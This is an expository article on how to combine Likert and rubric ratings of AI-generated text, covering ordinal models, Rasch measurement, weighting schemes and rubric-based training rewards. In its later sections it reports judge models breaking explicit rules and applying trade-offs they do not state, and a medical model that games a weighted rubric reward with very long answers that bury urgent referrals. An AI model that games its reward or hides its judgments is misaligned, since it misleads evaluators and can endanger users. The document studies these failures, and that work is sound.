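Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested SPA on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Ninety crowdworkers read stories for five prompts and judged them with both SPA and five-point ratings. The researchers expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest model (ada), and people and the largest model (davinci) to tie. SPA's results matched all five expectations, and the mean ratings matched two.

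Each larger model still had a higher mean rating than the next smaller one, by 0.64, 0.32 and 0.24 points, but the two smaller gaps weren't statistically significant. The only significant result that contradicted an expectation was davinci's 0.39-point lead over the human writers. A tie was expected because of an earlier finding that people couldn't tell the two apart, but that doesn't prove that people like both equally. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SPA detects differences than that averaging reverses them. However, SPA doesn't measure how much better one system is than another.

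### Ordinal models and statistical power

An evaluator who already has ratings can analyse them with a model that doesn't assume equal steps. An ordered probit model places each text on a continuous scale of quality, and estimated cut-offs $\tau_k$ divide that scale into ratings. If $\eta$ is the quality that the model predicts and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$P(\text{rating}=k)=\Phi(\tau_k-\eta)-\Phi(\tau_{k-1}-\eta)$$

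*What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) uses a mixed-effects version, in which $\eta$ combines the effect of the system with adjustments for individual raters and items, since some raters score generously or favor one system.

Howcroft and Rieser compared the ordinal model with a linear mixed-effects model, which treats the labels as evenly spaced numbers. They fitted the ordinal model to existing ratings of generated text and used the estimates to simulate new experiments. Each experiment compared two systems, using 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 ratings per item. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the distance between neighbouring cut-offs to the full distance. They ran 100 experiments for each combination and measured each model's statistical power, the proportion of experiments in which the difference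 was significant under that model.

The ordinal model had more power than the linear model in every setting, especially when ratings varied widely or the difference was small. With 50 items, it did about as well as the linear model did with 100. In the real datasets, nine of twelve estimated differences between systems were smaller than three-quarters of the distance between cut-offs. With 100 items and three ratings each, detecting a difference of that size with 80% power required the ordinal model, unless the ratings varied little.

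Howcroft and Rieser generated the data with an ordinal model, so the ordinal analysis's assumptions matched the data, and its advantage may be smaller on real ratings. Every simulated pair of systems truly differed, so the results can't show how often either model finds a difference where none exists.

The two kinds of analysis can also give opposite results about which option is better. In an example from *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), a model that treats ratings as evenly spaced clearly ranks one film above another, and an ordered probit model clearly reverses that ranking. The ordered probit model fits those ratings much better.

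*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that stretching the underlying scale can also reverse an ordered probit model's ranking of two groups, even when the model fits well, unless the groups have exactly the same variance. An ordinal model does not assume that the labels are evenly spaced, but it still assumes that equal distances on its own scale are equal amounts of quality.

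### The case for averaging anyway

Defenders of averaging cite studies going back to the 1930s that found common tests such as the t-test usually give sound answers even when the data violate their assumptions. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, reports that using rating scales instead of continuous measurements causes only a modest loss of statistical power, and suggests samples about 25% larger to compensate.

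Williams adds that these tests assume something about how errors are distributed but usually nothing about the level of measurement. A researcher who chose the labels 1 to 5 may not care what would happen if the top label were 9. Stevens conceded that breaking his rule often led to fruitful results.

This defence mainly concerns whether a gap between mean ratings is larger than chance would produce. It doesn't show that the system with the higher mean has better texts. In the example of A and B, collecting thousands more ratings in the same proportions would make B's lead highly significant, but scoring the top label as 9 would still put A ahead.

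Another defence is that a sum of several ratings is an interval measurement even if each rating is only ordinal. Williams rejects this because adding ratings gives no way to check whether two differences are equal, although it may make their distribution look more normal.

Averaging is safest when one system's ratings stochastically dominate the other's, which is more likely when the gap between their means is large and their ratings are similarly spread out. The ranking of two systems with close means is much less reliable if one is consistent and the other alternates between excellent and poor texts.

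### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model is a way to build an interval scale from ordered ratings. It has a long history in educational testing, where examiners differ in strictness. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied it to ratings of news summaries by people and by 17 judge models. For item $i$, rater $r$ and dimension $d$, they write the log-odds of a rating of $c+1$ rather than $c$ as

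$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the item's quality, $\rho_r$ is the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to get good scores on the dimension, and the threshold $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move from category $c$ to the next. All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds. One extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring ratings rather than the lower by about 2.7, wherever the two are on the scale.

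Suppose a text has a quality of 1.5, and the dimension being rated has a difficulty of 0.2 and thresholds of −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the first three terms give 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Subtracting each threshold gives the log-odds of each rating over the one below it, which are 2.8, 1.5, 0.1 and −1.2. The odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are therefore $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1 to 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the first three terms give 1.8 instead.

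| Rating | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 37.4% | 15.3% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 45.9% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 37.6% |
| Expected rating | 3.57 | 4.20 |

The model treats the 0.63-point gap as a difference between raters and assigns the text the same quality in both cases. This works only if the raters' work overlaps. If each rater scores a different system, neither the model nor standardising can separate the raters' severity from the systems' quality.

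The example also shows how mean ratings compress differences near the top. For the lenient rater, one more logit of quality raises the expected rating by only 0.43, from 4.20 to 4.63. Suppose this rater scores two systems, one with two texts at a quality of 1.5 and the other with one text at 0.5 and one at 2.5. Both average 1.5 logits, but their expected mean ratings are 4.20 and 4.10, so the consistent system appears to be better.

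Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose replacing simple averages on leaderboards with this kind of model, combined with a model of pairwise comparisons. In simulations of 30 systems, the combined model recovered the true ranking better than average scores did in almost all settings. The test favored the combined model because the simulated data contained the kinds of bias it corrects.

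The logit scale is an interval scale only if the Rasch model is right. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that researchers using Rasch measurement attribute a poor fit to the questions, the raters or the definition of the quality, rather than changing the model. One check is whether the thresholds rise from each category to the next. If two neighbouring thresholds are in the wrong order, the category between them is never the most likely rating, and the evaluator may need to merge it with another. When nine judge models rated social media comments for hate speech, the thresholds for a question about violence were out of order even though the judges agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), so high agreement doesn't show that a scale's categories work as intended.

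Even a good fit doesn't prove that equal numbers of logits are equal amounts of quality in any other sense. As with the ordered probit model, a version with a stretched quality scale and an equation adjusted to match would fit the ratings equally well.

### One quality for every dimension

Cong and colleagues' equation gives each item a single quality value that applies to every dimension. A difficult dimension lowers the expected ratings of all items, but the model has no term for an item that is strong on one dimension and weak on another.

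Suppose every rater gives one proposal a 5 for novelty and a 2 for feasibility, and gives another the reverse. If every rater scores every item on every dimension, the model's estimate of quality depends only on an item's total score, so both proposals get the same estimate. The model also predicts the same novelty rating for both and treats the real difference between them as error. A high score on one dimension therefore offsets a low score on another as fully as it does in an ordinary mean. With complete data, the model ranks items in the same order as their means and changes only the distances between them.

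The same problem arises when one system does better on some dimensions and worse on others. In Yu and Qiu's benchmark, InciteResearch beat the plain prompt on novelty and impact but lost on feasibility. A single quality can't account for that pattern, because a system with more of it would have higher expected ratings on all three dimensions.

Reliability, the usual measure of precision, doesn't reveal this problem. Cong and colleagues report that the model separated the summaries with a reliability of 0.86 for human ratings and 0.95 for judge models. But its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points for human ratings and 0.83 for judge models, on a scale four points wide. Some of that error is ordinary disagreement between raters, and some may come from summaries whose quality is uneven across criteria. Katoch and colleagues list the assumption of a single underlying ability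 as a limitation of their model.

An evaluator can avoid the assumption by fitting a separate model for each dimension. As a compromise, *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) gives each item a separate quality for each dimension but estimates how strongly those qualities are correlated. If coherent summaries also tend to be relevant, a high coherence rating slightly raises the estimate for relevance. The model also estimates how well each judge distinguishes good items from bad ones on each dimension, and gives unreliable judges less weight. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated more closely with human ratings than those from the other methods tested for combining scores, including the plain mean over judges. Each item still gets a separate score for each dimension, so an evaluator who wants a single ranking must decide how much each dimension should count.

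## What does averaging across dimensions assume?

The last step of a rubric evaluation turns a profile into one number. In general, the composite is a weighted sum of the scores on the $D$ dimensions:

$$C=\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d\,x_d,\qquad w_d\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{d} w_d=1$$

A plain mean gives each of the $D$ dimensions a weight of $1/D$. In a weighted mean with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ on dimensions $a$ and $b$, a gain of $w_a/w_b$ points on $b$ offsets a one-point loss on $a$. With equal weights, a one-point gain on any dimension offsets a one-point loss on any other.

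Averaging assumes that a gain on one dimension offsets a loss on another at the same rate everywhere on the scale. It also counts each dimension independently, so a proposal gets the same credit for novelty whether or not anyone could carry it out.

### Compensation

*MultiAgentBench* (2025), a benchmark for groups of agents that work together, includes a task in which the agents write a research idea. In the original prompt, a judge model must rate the idea's innovation, safety and feasibility from 1 to 5 and return the three ratings separately. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved this benchmark and six others into a common framework. In their version of the prompt, the judge must average the three ratings and return the result as a final score, with no fields for the separate ratings. The prompt's example, with ratings of 4, 5 and 3, gives a final score of 4.

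An idea rated 5, 1 and 5 gets the same final score, 3.67, as an idea rated 4, 3 and 4. The first idea has the lowest possible rating for safety, which in this prompt also covers ethical and legal concerns. Three five-point ratings can form 125 profiles, but their mean can take only 13 values, and 15 of the profiles have a mean of 3.67.

Averaging over more dimensions gives each one less weight. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, rates proposals from 1 to 5 on twelve dimensions and defines the overall score as their unweighted mean. A one-point drop on a single dimension lowers that mean by 0.08. If two systems both score close to 5 on eight dimensions and one scores a full point lower on each of the other four, their overall scores differ by about 0.33. The benchmark publishes all twelve means beside the overall score because the overall score compresses differences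 when the validity and feasibility scores are near the ceiling.

Choosing which dimensions to score also sets the weights in the average. If an evaluator splits novelty into four dimensions but keeps clarity as one, novelty gets four times the weight of clarity, even though the formula weights every dimension equally.

### Hidden weights

A dimension can influence the ranking only if items differ on it. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the scores on dimension $d$, that dimension's share of the composite's variance is

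$$\frac{w_d^2\sigma_d^2}{\sum_{k} w_k^2\sigma_k^2}$$

Suppose an evaluator gives equal weights to two uncorrelated dimensions with standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.5. The first dimension contributes 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 94%, of the composite's variance. The composite has a correlation of 0.97 with the first dimension and 0.24 with the second, so it ranks the texts almost as the first dimension would alone. The texts may really differ little on the second dimension, or the judge may give nearly every text a 4 out of habit. In the second case, the judge's habit determines how much the dimension counts.

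Standardising each dimension across items would equalise the spreads but also magnify noise in any dimension where the real differences are small. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. Their judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric, and the score is the log of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". They define a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion's influence on the total is its weight multiplied by its gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so equally weighted criteria had very unequal influence.

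Fan and colleagues then used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. This made the rankings worse: the share of response groups that the total ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain leaves more noise than dividing by a large one. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 4, rescaling turns the noise into 0.2 for the first and 2 for the second, which is twice the size of the signal. Limiting how much any one criterion could add to the gap between two responses worked better than equalising the gains.

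Other researchers calculate the weights from the scores. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, object that a simple average treats all criteria as equally important and ignores how well each one separates good texts from bad ones. They split texts into a high and a low group using an outside signal, such as the number of votes a product review received, and give more weight to criteria whose scores differ more between the groups. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, give more weight to criteria with a wide spread of scores and less to criteria that correlate with others, because averaging two criteria that rise and fall together counts the same information twice. Such a correlation can come from a real link between the two qualities or from a halo effect.

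Weights like these measure how informative a criterion is, not how important it is. If every proposal in a batch is equally unsafe, the safety scores don't distinguish between them, so safety gets a weight of zero. Shen and colleagues partly avoid this by combining the calculated weights with importance weights that a language model assigns when it writes the criteria.

### Rankings under 10,000 weightings

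If nobody can justify one set of weights, an evaluator can try many and see whether the ranking changes. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) did this in *aiXamine* for a leaderboard of 121 language models. Each model's overall score is the plain mean of its scores on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy. These are benchmark scores rather than Likert ratings, but they are averaged in the same way.

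One analysis compared the equal-weight ranking with the rankings produced by 10,000 random sets of weights, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.775, so about 11% of pairs changed order on average. The broad tiers stayed stable, but the order within a tier depended on the weights.

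Deniz and colleagues also wrote six sets of weights for particular uses. The healthcare set emphasises hallucination and privacy, and the coding assistant set emphasises code security. Among the top 15 models, tau between two of these rankings averaged 0.455, so on average 27% of model pairs changed order. GPT-4o's best and worst positions were 13 places apart. These rankings should disagree more than those in the random test, because this test compares specialised weightings with one another, while the random test compares each weighting with the equal one in the middle.

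Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5, two models near the top, both have an overall score of 80.0. Claude leads by 98.5 to 73.6 on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but Gemma leads by 79.0 to 62.7 on fairness and bias. Almost any unequal weighting breaks the tie, and which model ranks higher depends on which aspects gain weight.

### Profiles that no weighting ranks first

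Trying every possible weighting can still miss a good option. Suppose three proposals, scored from 0 to 1 on two dimensions, get (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). In any pair, each proposal scores higher on one dimension, so none dominates another. If the dimensions have weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted averages are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the balanced proposal never comes first.

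On a graph with one axis per dimension, the balanced profile lies below the straight line between the other two. A weighted sum can rank a profile first only if that profile lies on the outer edge of the set, so no choice of weights ranks the balanced one first. A balanced profile of (0.55, 0.55) would lie above the line and rank first for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55, including equal weights.

An evaluator who wants at least moderate quality on both dimensions would choose (0.45, 0.45), because each of the other two profiles fails completely on one dimension. No linear composite ranks (0.45, 0.45) first among the three, so the evaluator needs a nonlinear rule.

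### Geometric means, minimums, thresholds and dominance

The profiles (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same mean. Other rules treat them differently:

| Rule | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Preferred profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| At least 0.3 on each | Fails | Passes | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Dominance | | | Undecided |

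The geometric mean multiplies the $D$ scores and takes the $D$-th root. A high score can still offset a low one, but by ratio instead of by points, so if one score halves, another has to double to keep the mean the same. Low scores therefore lower the result more than they do in an ordinary mean.

The geometric mean needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which a rubric rarely has. Rescaling ratings linearly from 1–5 to 0–1 turns the lowest rating into 0, and a single 0 makes the product 0. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 become 1, 1 and 0, so their geometric mean is 0, the same as for a text rated 1 on all three dimensions. On the original scale, the geometric means would be 2.92 and 1.

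Rescaling can reverse a ranking based on geometric means. On a 1-to-5 scale, ratings of 5 and 2 have a higher geometric mean than ratings of 3.1 and 3.1 (3.16 versus 3.10). After linear rescaling to 0–1, they have a lower one (0.50 versus 0.53). The arithmetic mean preserves the ranking if all dimensions share a scale.

*AdaRubric* (2026) offers a weighted mean, a geometric mean and a minimum for combining an agent's 1-to-5 scores. It applies them to the successive steps of a task within one dimension, but the arithmetic is the same across dimensions. Its geometric mean replaces any score below 0.00000001 with that number, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. No score on a 1-to-5 scale is that low, so the floor has no effect there. But if an evaluator first rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, scores of 1, 1 and 0 would average about 0.002 with this floor and 0.22 with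 a floor of 0.01, so the result would depend largely on an arbitrary choice of floor.

The minimum allows no compensation, because it ignores every dimension except the worst. Profiles of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) therefore tie. It is also sensitive to noise, because it tends to select the dimension with the most negative error. If a text deserves the same score on three dimensions and each rating has independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of the three ratings falls 0.42 points below the deserved score on average. Adding dimensions increases the shortfall.

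An evaluator who combines dimensions with the minimum or the geometric mean also has to decide whether to do so before or after averaging over proposals. Suppose a system writes two proposals, one scoring 5 and 1 on two dimensions and the other scoring 1 and 5. Averaging over proposals first gives 3 on each dimension, so the minimum is 3. Taking each proposal's minimum first gives 1 and 1, so the mean is 1. The second order is right if somebody has to use the proposals one at a time. A weighted mean gives the same result in either order.

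Thresholds require a minimum score on each dimension. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) used one to check its automatically generated scenarios for safety tests of AI agents. Two annotators each rated 160 scenarios for correctness of the risk label, realism and tool design. A judgment passed only if all three ratings were at least 3, the point labelled "acceptable", and 307 of 320 judgments passed. Under this rule, ratings of 3, 3 and 3 pass while 5, 5 and 2 fail, although the second set has the higher mean. Thresholds suit deciding whether to keep an item. They are less useful for ranking, because they don't distinguish between items that pass, and a rater's choice between a 2 and a 3 can decide the outcome.

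An evaluator can combine thresholds with averaging by removing items that fall below the threshold on any dimension and ranking the rest by their mean. High scores can then offset lower ones only in items that are acceptable on every dimension.

Dominance requires no weights or exchange rates between dimensions, but it leaves many comparisons undecided. If two profiles differ on each of three independent dimensions and each is equally likely to be better on any of them, one dominates the other a quarter of the time. With twelve such dimensions, this happens about once in 2,000 comparisons. Scores on real dimensions usually rise and fall together to some extent, so dominance decides more comparisons than this.

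### When a rubric settles a comparison

Dominance and a fixed weighting are the two ends of a range. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, describe what lies between them. A rubric may permit many weightings, either because it states limits on them or because it says nothing about trade-offs. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of permitted weightings, the rubric settles a comparison in favor of text A over text B only if A wins under all of them:

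$$\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\ \sum_{d} w_d\,(a_d-b_d)>0$$

In an example from Pan and colleagues, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A describes two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way in at most twelve words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria and fails the two that the other meets. If A's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin. A rubric that permits both weightings doesn't determine a winner, so a judge that picks one has added its own value judgment. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't state the trade-off it used.

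Narrowing the range of weights settles more comparisons. On Yu and Qiu's published means, InciteResearch beats the plain prompt under every weighting that gives feasibility less than 62% of the total weight. Narrowing the range is legitimate if the evaluator declares it, because readers can then see which results follow from the scores and which depend on the added assumption. Every permitted weight must also be above zero, because a text that is better on one dimension and equal on the rest would only tie if that dimension had zero weight.

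Pan and colleagues measured the effect of such assumptions with HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria and also named an overall winner. They let each criterion's weight range from 20% to 40%. If three criteria favor one model and the fourth favors the other, the first model gets at least 60% of the weight, so it wins under every permitted weighting. If two criteria favor one model, one favors the other and the fourth is a tie, the first model may only tie at 40% each, so the comparison remains undecided.

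The counts for 30,425 comparisons show how often each assumption matters. The last column excludes comparisons that the person declared an overall tie.

| What decides the comparison | Comparisons | Disagreement with the person's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Every weighting from 20% to 40%, but not dominance | 756 | 3.9% |
| Equal weights only | 2,222 | 13.1% |
| Nothing (equal weights give a tie) | 3,715 | |

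An equally weighted mean picks a winner in 88% of the comparisons and differs from the person's overall choice in only 1.9% of those with a clear winner. This is good evidence that the plain mean summarizes one person's own scores well, although in another dataset disagreement rose steeply when other raters' scores replaced the person's own. Most of the agreement comes from comparisons that need no weighting. Where the result depends on the weights being equal, the mean differs from the person's choice about one time in eight.

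Evaluators can protect a criterion they consider vital by changing the range of weights it can have. When Pan and colleagues allowed trust, ethics and safety to have up to 55% of the weight, the rule no longer produced a winner if that criterion favored a different option from the other three, because the other three could then have as little as 45% of the weight between them.

### Do judge models notice undecided comparisons?

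Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judge models can identify cases where a rubric doesn't determine which of two answers is better. It contains pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing 66 with 11. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one answer passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. In 289, both answers pass the same criteria, and in 1,345, each answer passes at least one criterion that the other fails.

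In the main test, the prompt states which answer is better on each criterion, so the judge doesn't have to read the answers. The prompt also gives a complete rule: the judge names a winner only if one answer dominates, reports equality if the answers tie on every criterion, and otherwise reports that the comparison is undetermined. The judge may not add weights or priorities, or count how many criteria each answer wins.

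Six open-weight models, running without a reasoning stage, applied the rule correctly in every case of dominance and equality. But on the 1,345 conflicts they still named winners, at rates from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. These errors can't come from misreading the answers, because the models received the correct result for every criterion.

The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases across the six models, the judge chose the same answer both times, and it always followed the forbidden majority count. Many other choices depended on position. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked the answer in the same position both times, so its 81% mostly reflects position bias and is weak evidence of its preferences among the criteria.

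Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Three models with reasoning turned on judged every possible combination of results on the five criteria, in three notations. They broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts and made no errors on the other combinations.

The result was different when the judges read the answers themselves and the prompt didn't specify how to resolve trade-offs. GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicts in both orders, for 400 judgments. With an explicit rule for resolving trade-offs, it never named a winner. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176 judgments, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all 400) it did not state the trade-off that its choice required. Its own scores for the criteria showed a conflict each time, so it had detected one. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

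An evaluator may want the judge to decide how to weigh the criteria and name a winner without a stated rule. But if the judge doesn't explain how it weighed them, a reader can't tell whether the result came from the rubric or from the judge. The evaluator can avoid this by asking for separate scores and calculating the composite outside the model, with a formula that shows the weights.

A calculation outside the model still depends on the judge's scores. Pan and colleagues also tested 23 pairs of open-ended responses on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, four reasoning judges named winners in 36% to 86% of their valid judgments. Whenever a judge named a winner, its own scores showed one response dominating the other, so it had applied the rule correctly to scores that differed from the human raters' scores.

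### Composites as training rewards

Averaging lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another, which misleads readers of an evaluation. This can do more damage when developers train a model to raise the combined score, because the model learns which points are easiest to earn. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the weighted sum serves as the reward. The criteria are often pass-or-fail checks instead of Likert ratings, but adding them up relies on the same assumptions as averaging ratings.

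*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to answer medical questions using a weighted sum of criteria. It measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria written for each question, which is the kind of rubric used in training. It also measured appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When two other judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

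The trained model wrote answers about four times as long. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long answer.

The reward explains the change because it is a sum in which every criterion adds a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can therefore add as much as a correct decision about urgency. To check this before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about 1 point from a paraphrase with the same meaning.

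The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the probabilities of meeting the criteria are independent, going from certain failure to certain success on one criterion raises the expected reward by the group's weight multiplied by the probabilities of meeting all the others. Take three criteria with a weight of 1 each. In a plain sum, this improvement on one of them adds 1 to the unnormalised reward. In a group with a weight of 3, it adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.12, if the model meets each of the others 20% of the time, and 2.43 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The model therefore gains little from meeting isolated easy criteria and most from completing a stage.

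ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that voids the group's credit for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. Further training runs separated these changes from other possible explanations:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
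| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But a single overall score for the whole list and a version that gave partial credit within each group (36.3) both did as well as ProRubric, so strict all-or-nothing scoring isn't essential. None of the successful methods rewards any criterion separately.

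None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its starting level. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a model can compensate for failing one group by meeting another. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, object that a weighted sum makes all gains "mutually compensatory". To prevent this, they label each criterion essential or additional and set the entire reward to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or earns only partial credit on two or more. On questions about images, models trained with this system averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The system also changed how the judge checked and rescaled the scores,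 so the comparison doesn't show how much these zero-reward thresholds contributed.

*MatrixReward* tests a change of formula more directly. Shen and colleagues compare the responses to a prompt in pairs and give each response a win rate on every criterion. They combine the best weighted win rates in the group into an ideal profile and the worst into an opposite profile. A response at distance $D^+$ from the ideal profile and $D^-$ from the opposite one receives a reward of $D^-/(D^++D^-)$. A model trained on this reward averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for one trained on a weighted average of the same win rates.

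This formula does not always give the more balanced profile a higher reward. If the best and worst profiles are (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the weights are equal, (0.6, 0.6) gets a higher reward than (1, 0.2), but (0.8, 0) gets a higher reward than (0.4, 0.4). The improvement therefore doesn't show that penalising uneven profiles helped.

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the method of combining scores hardly matters once the criteria and the judgments are fixed. They tested how often the total score identified the better of two responses. With one judge model, a simple weighted sum was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% to 72.6% for three more elaborate rules. With another judge, the best alternative beat the simple sum by only 0.27 percentage points. They conclude that evaluators gain more from better criteria than from a more sophisticated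 formula.

This result can be reconciled with the medical experiment. Qian and colleagues compared rules that differ in their weights and in whether they combine scores in stages, and changing the weights didn't help in the medical experiment either. They also tested the rules on responses from models that hadn't been trained to exploit the rubric. When one response is better on most criteria, as in most HUMAINE comparisons, nearly any rule gives the same winner. Training on a composite score pushes a model towards unusual responses that the rules rank differently, such as a long answer that meets many minor criteria but misses the urgent one. A plain weighted sum can therefore work well for comparing existing texts and still be a poor target for training.

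## What does a mean hide when research ideas are rated for novelty and feasibility?

A research idea can be weak because it is unoriginal or because nobody can carry it out, and the mean of its novelty and feasibility scores doesn't show which. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) collected expert ratings of both qualities, and later papers have reused those ratings to argue that novelty trades off against feasibility.

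### Human and AI ideas on two dimensions

Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote a project proposal on one of seven topics, such as factuality or coding. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, wrote a matching proposal on the same topic for each researcher. One of the study's authors picked a third set of 49 from the same agent's proposals, instead of relying on the agent's own ranking. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its origin.

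Seventy-nine expert reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea, scoring each idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The agent is outdated, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but they still show what happens when an evaluator combines ratings of ideas.

| Mean score | Human ideas | AI ideas | Hand-picked AI ideas |
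|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Mean of the four | 5.28 | 5.66 | 5.82 |
| Reviewers' overall score | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues tested the score gaps in three ways, treating each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas' lead on novelty was significant in all three tests, but their deficit on feasibility was not significant in any.

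The linear rule rescales the human ideas' scores to 0.427 for novelty and 0.623 for feasibility, which average 0.525. The AI ideas get 0.516 and 0.593, which average 0.554. The AI ideas rank first, but a reader who sees only the means can't tell that they scored higher on novelty and lower on feasibility.

Averaging also obscures the one clear result. The lead on novelty is about 3.4 standard errors, but the lead in the mean of novelty and feasibility is only about 1.6, calculated from the published standard deviations and correlation. Significance at the 5% level requires about 2.

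The ranking depends on the weights. If novelty has weight $w$ and feasibility has the rest, the AI ideas lead when

$$0.80\,w>0.27\,(1-w)$$

The AI ideas therefore come first only if novelty carries more than about 25% of the weight. For the hand-picked AI ideas, the threshold is 15%. Neither figure is precise, because the feasibility gap is uncertain. If the reviews are independent, the gap's 95% interval runs from a deficit of 0.77 points for the AI ideas to a lead of 0.23. They would need 49% of the weight on novelty to come first at the low end of that interval, and would come first under any weighting at the high end.

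The means also don't show where the scores fall relative to the scale's anchors. Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, reuse the study's novelty scale, on which a 5 means an idea's differences from existing work are too small for a new paper and a 6 means they could lead to one. The median novelty score was 5 for human ideas and 6 for AI ideas, so the 0.80-point gap spans the most important step on the scale.

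### The reviewers' overall score

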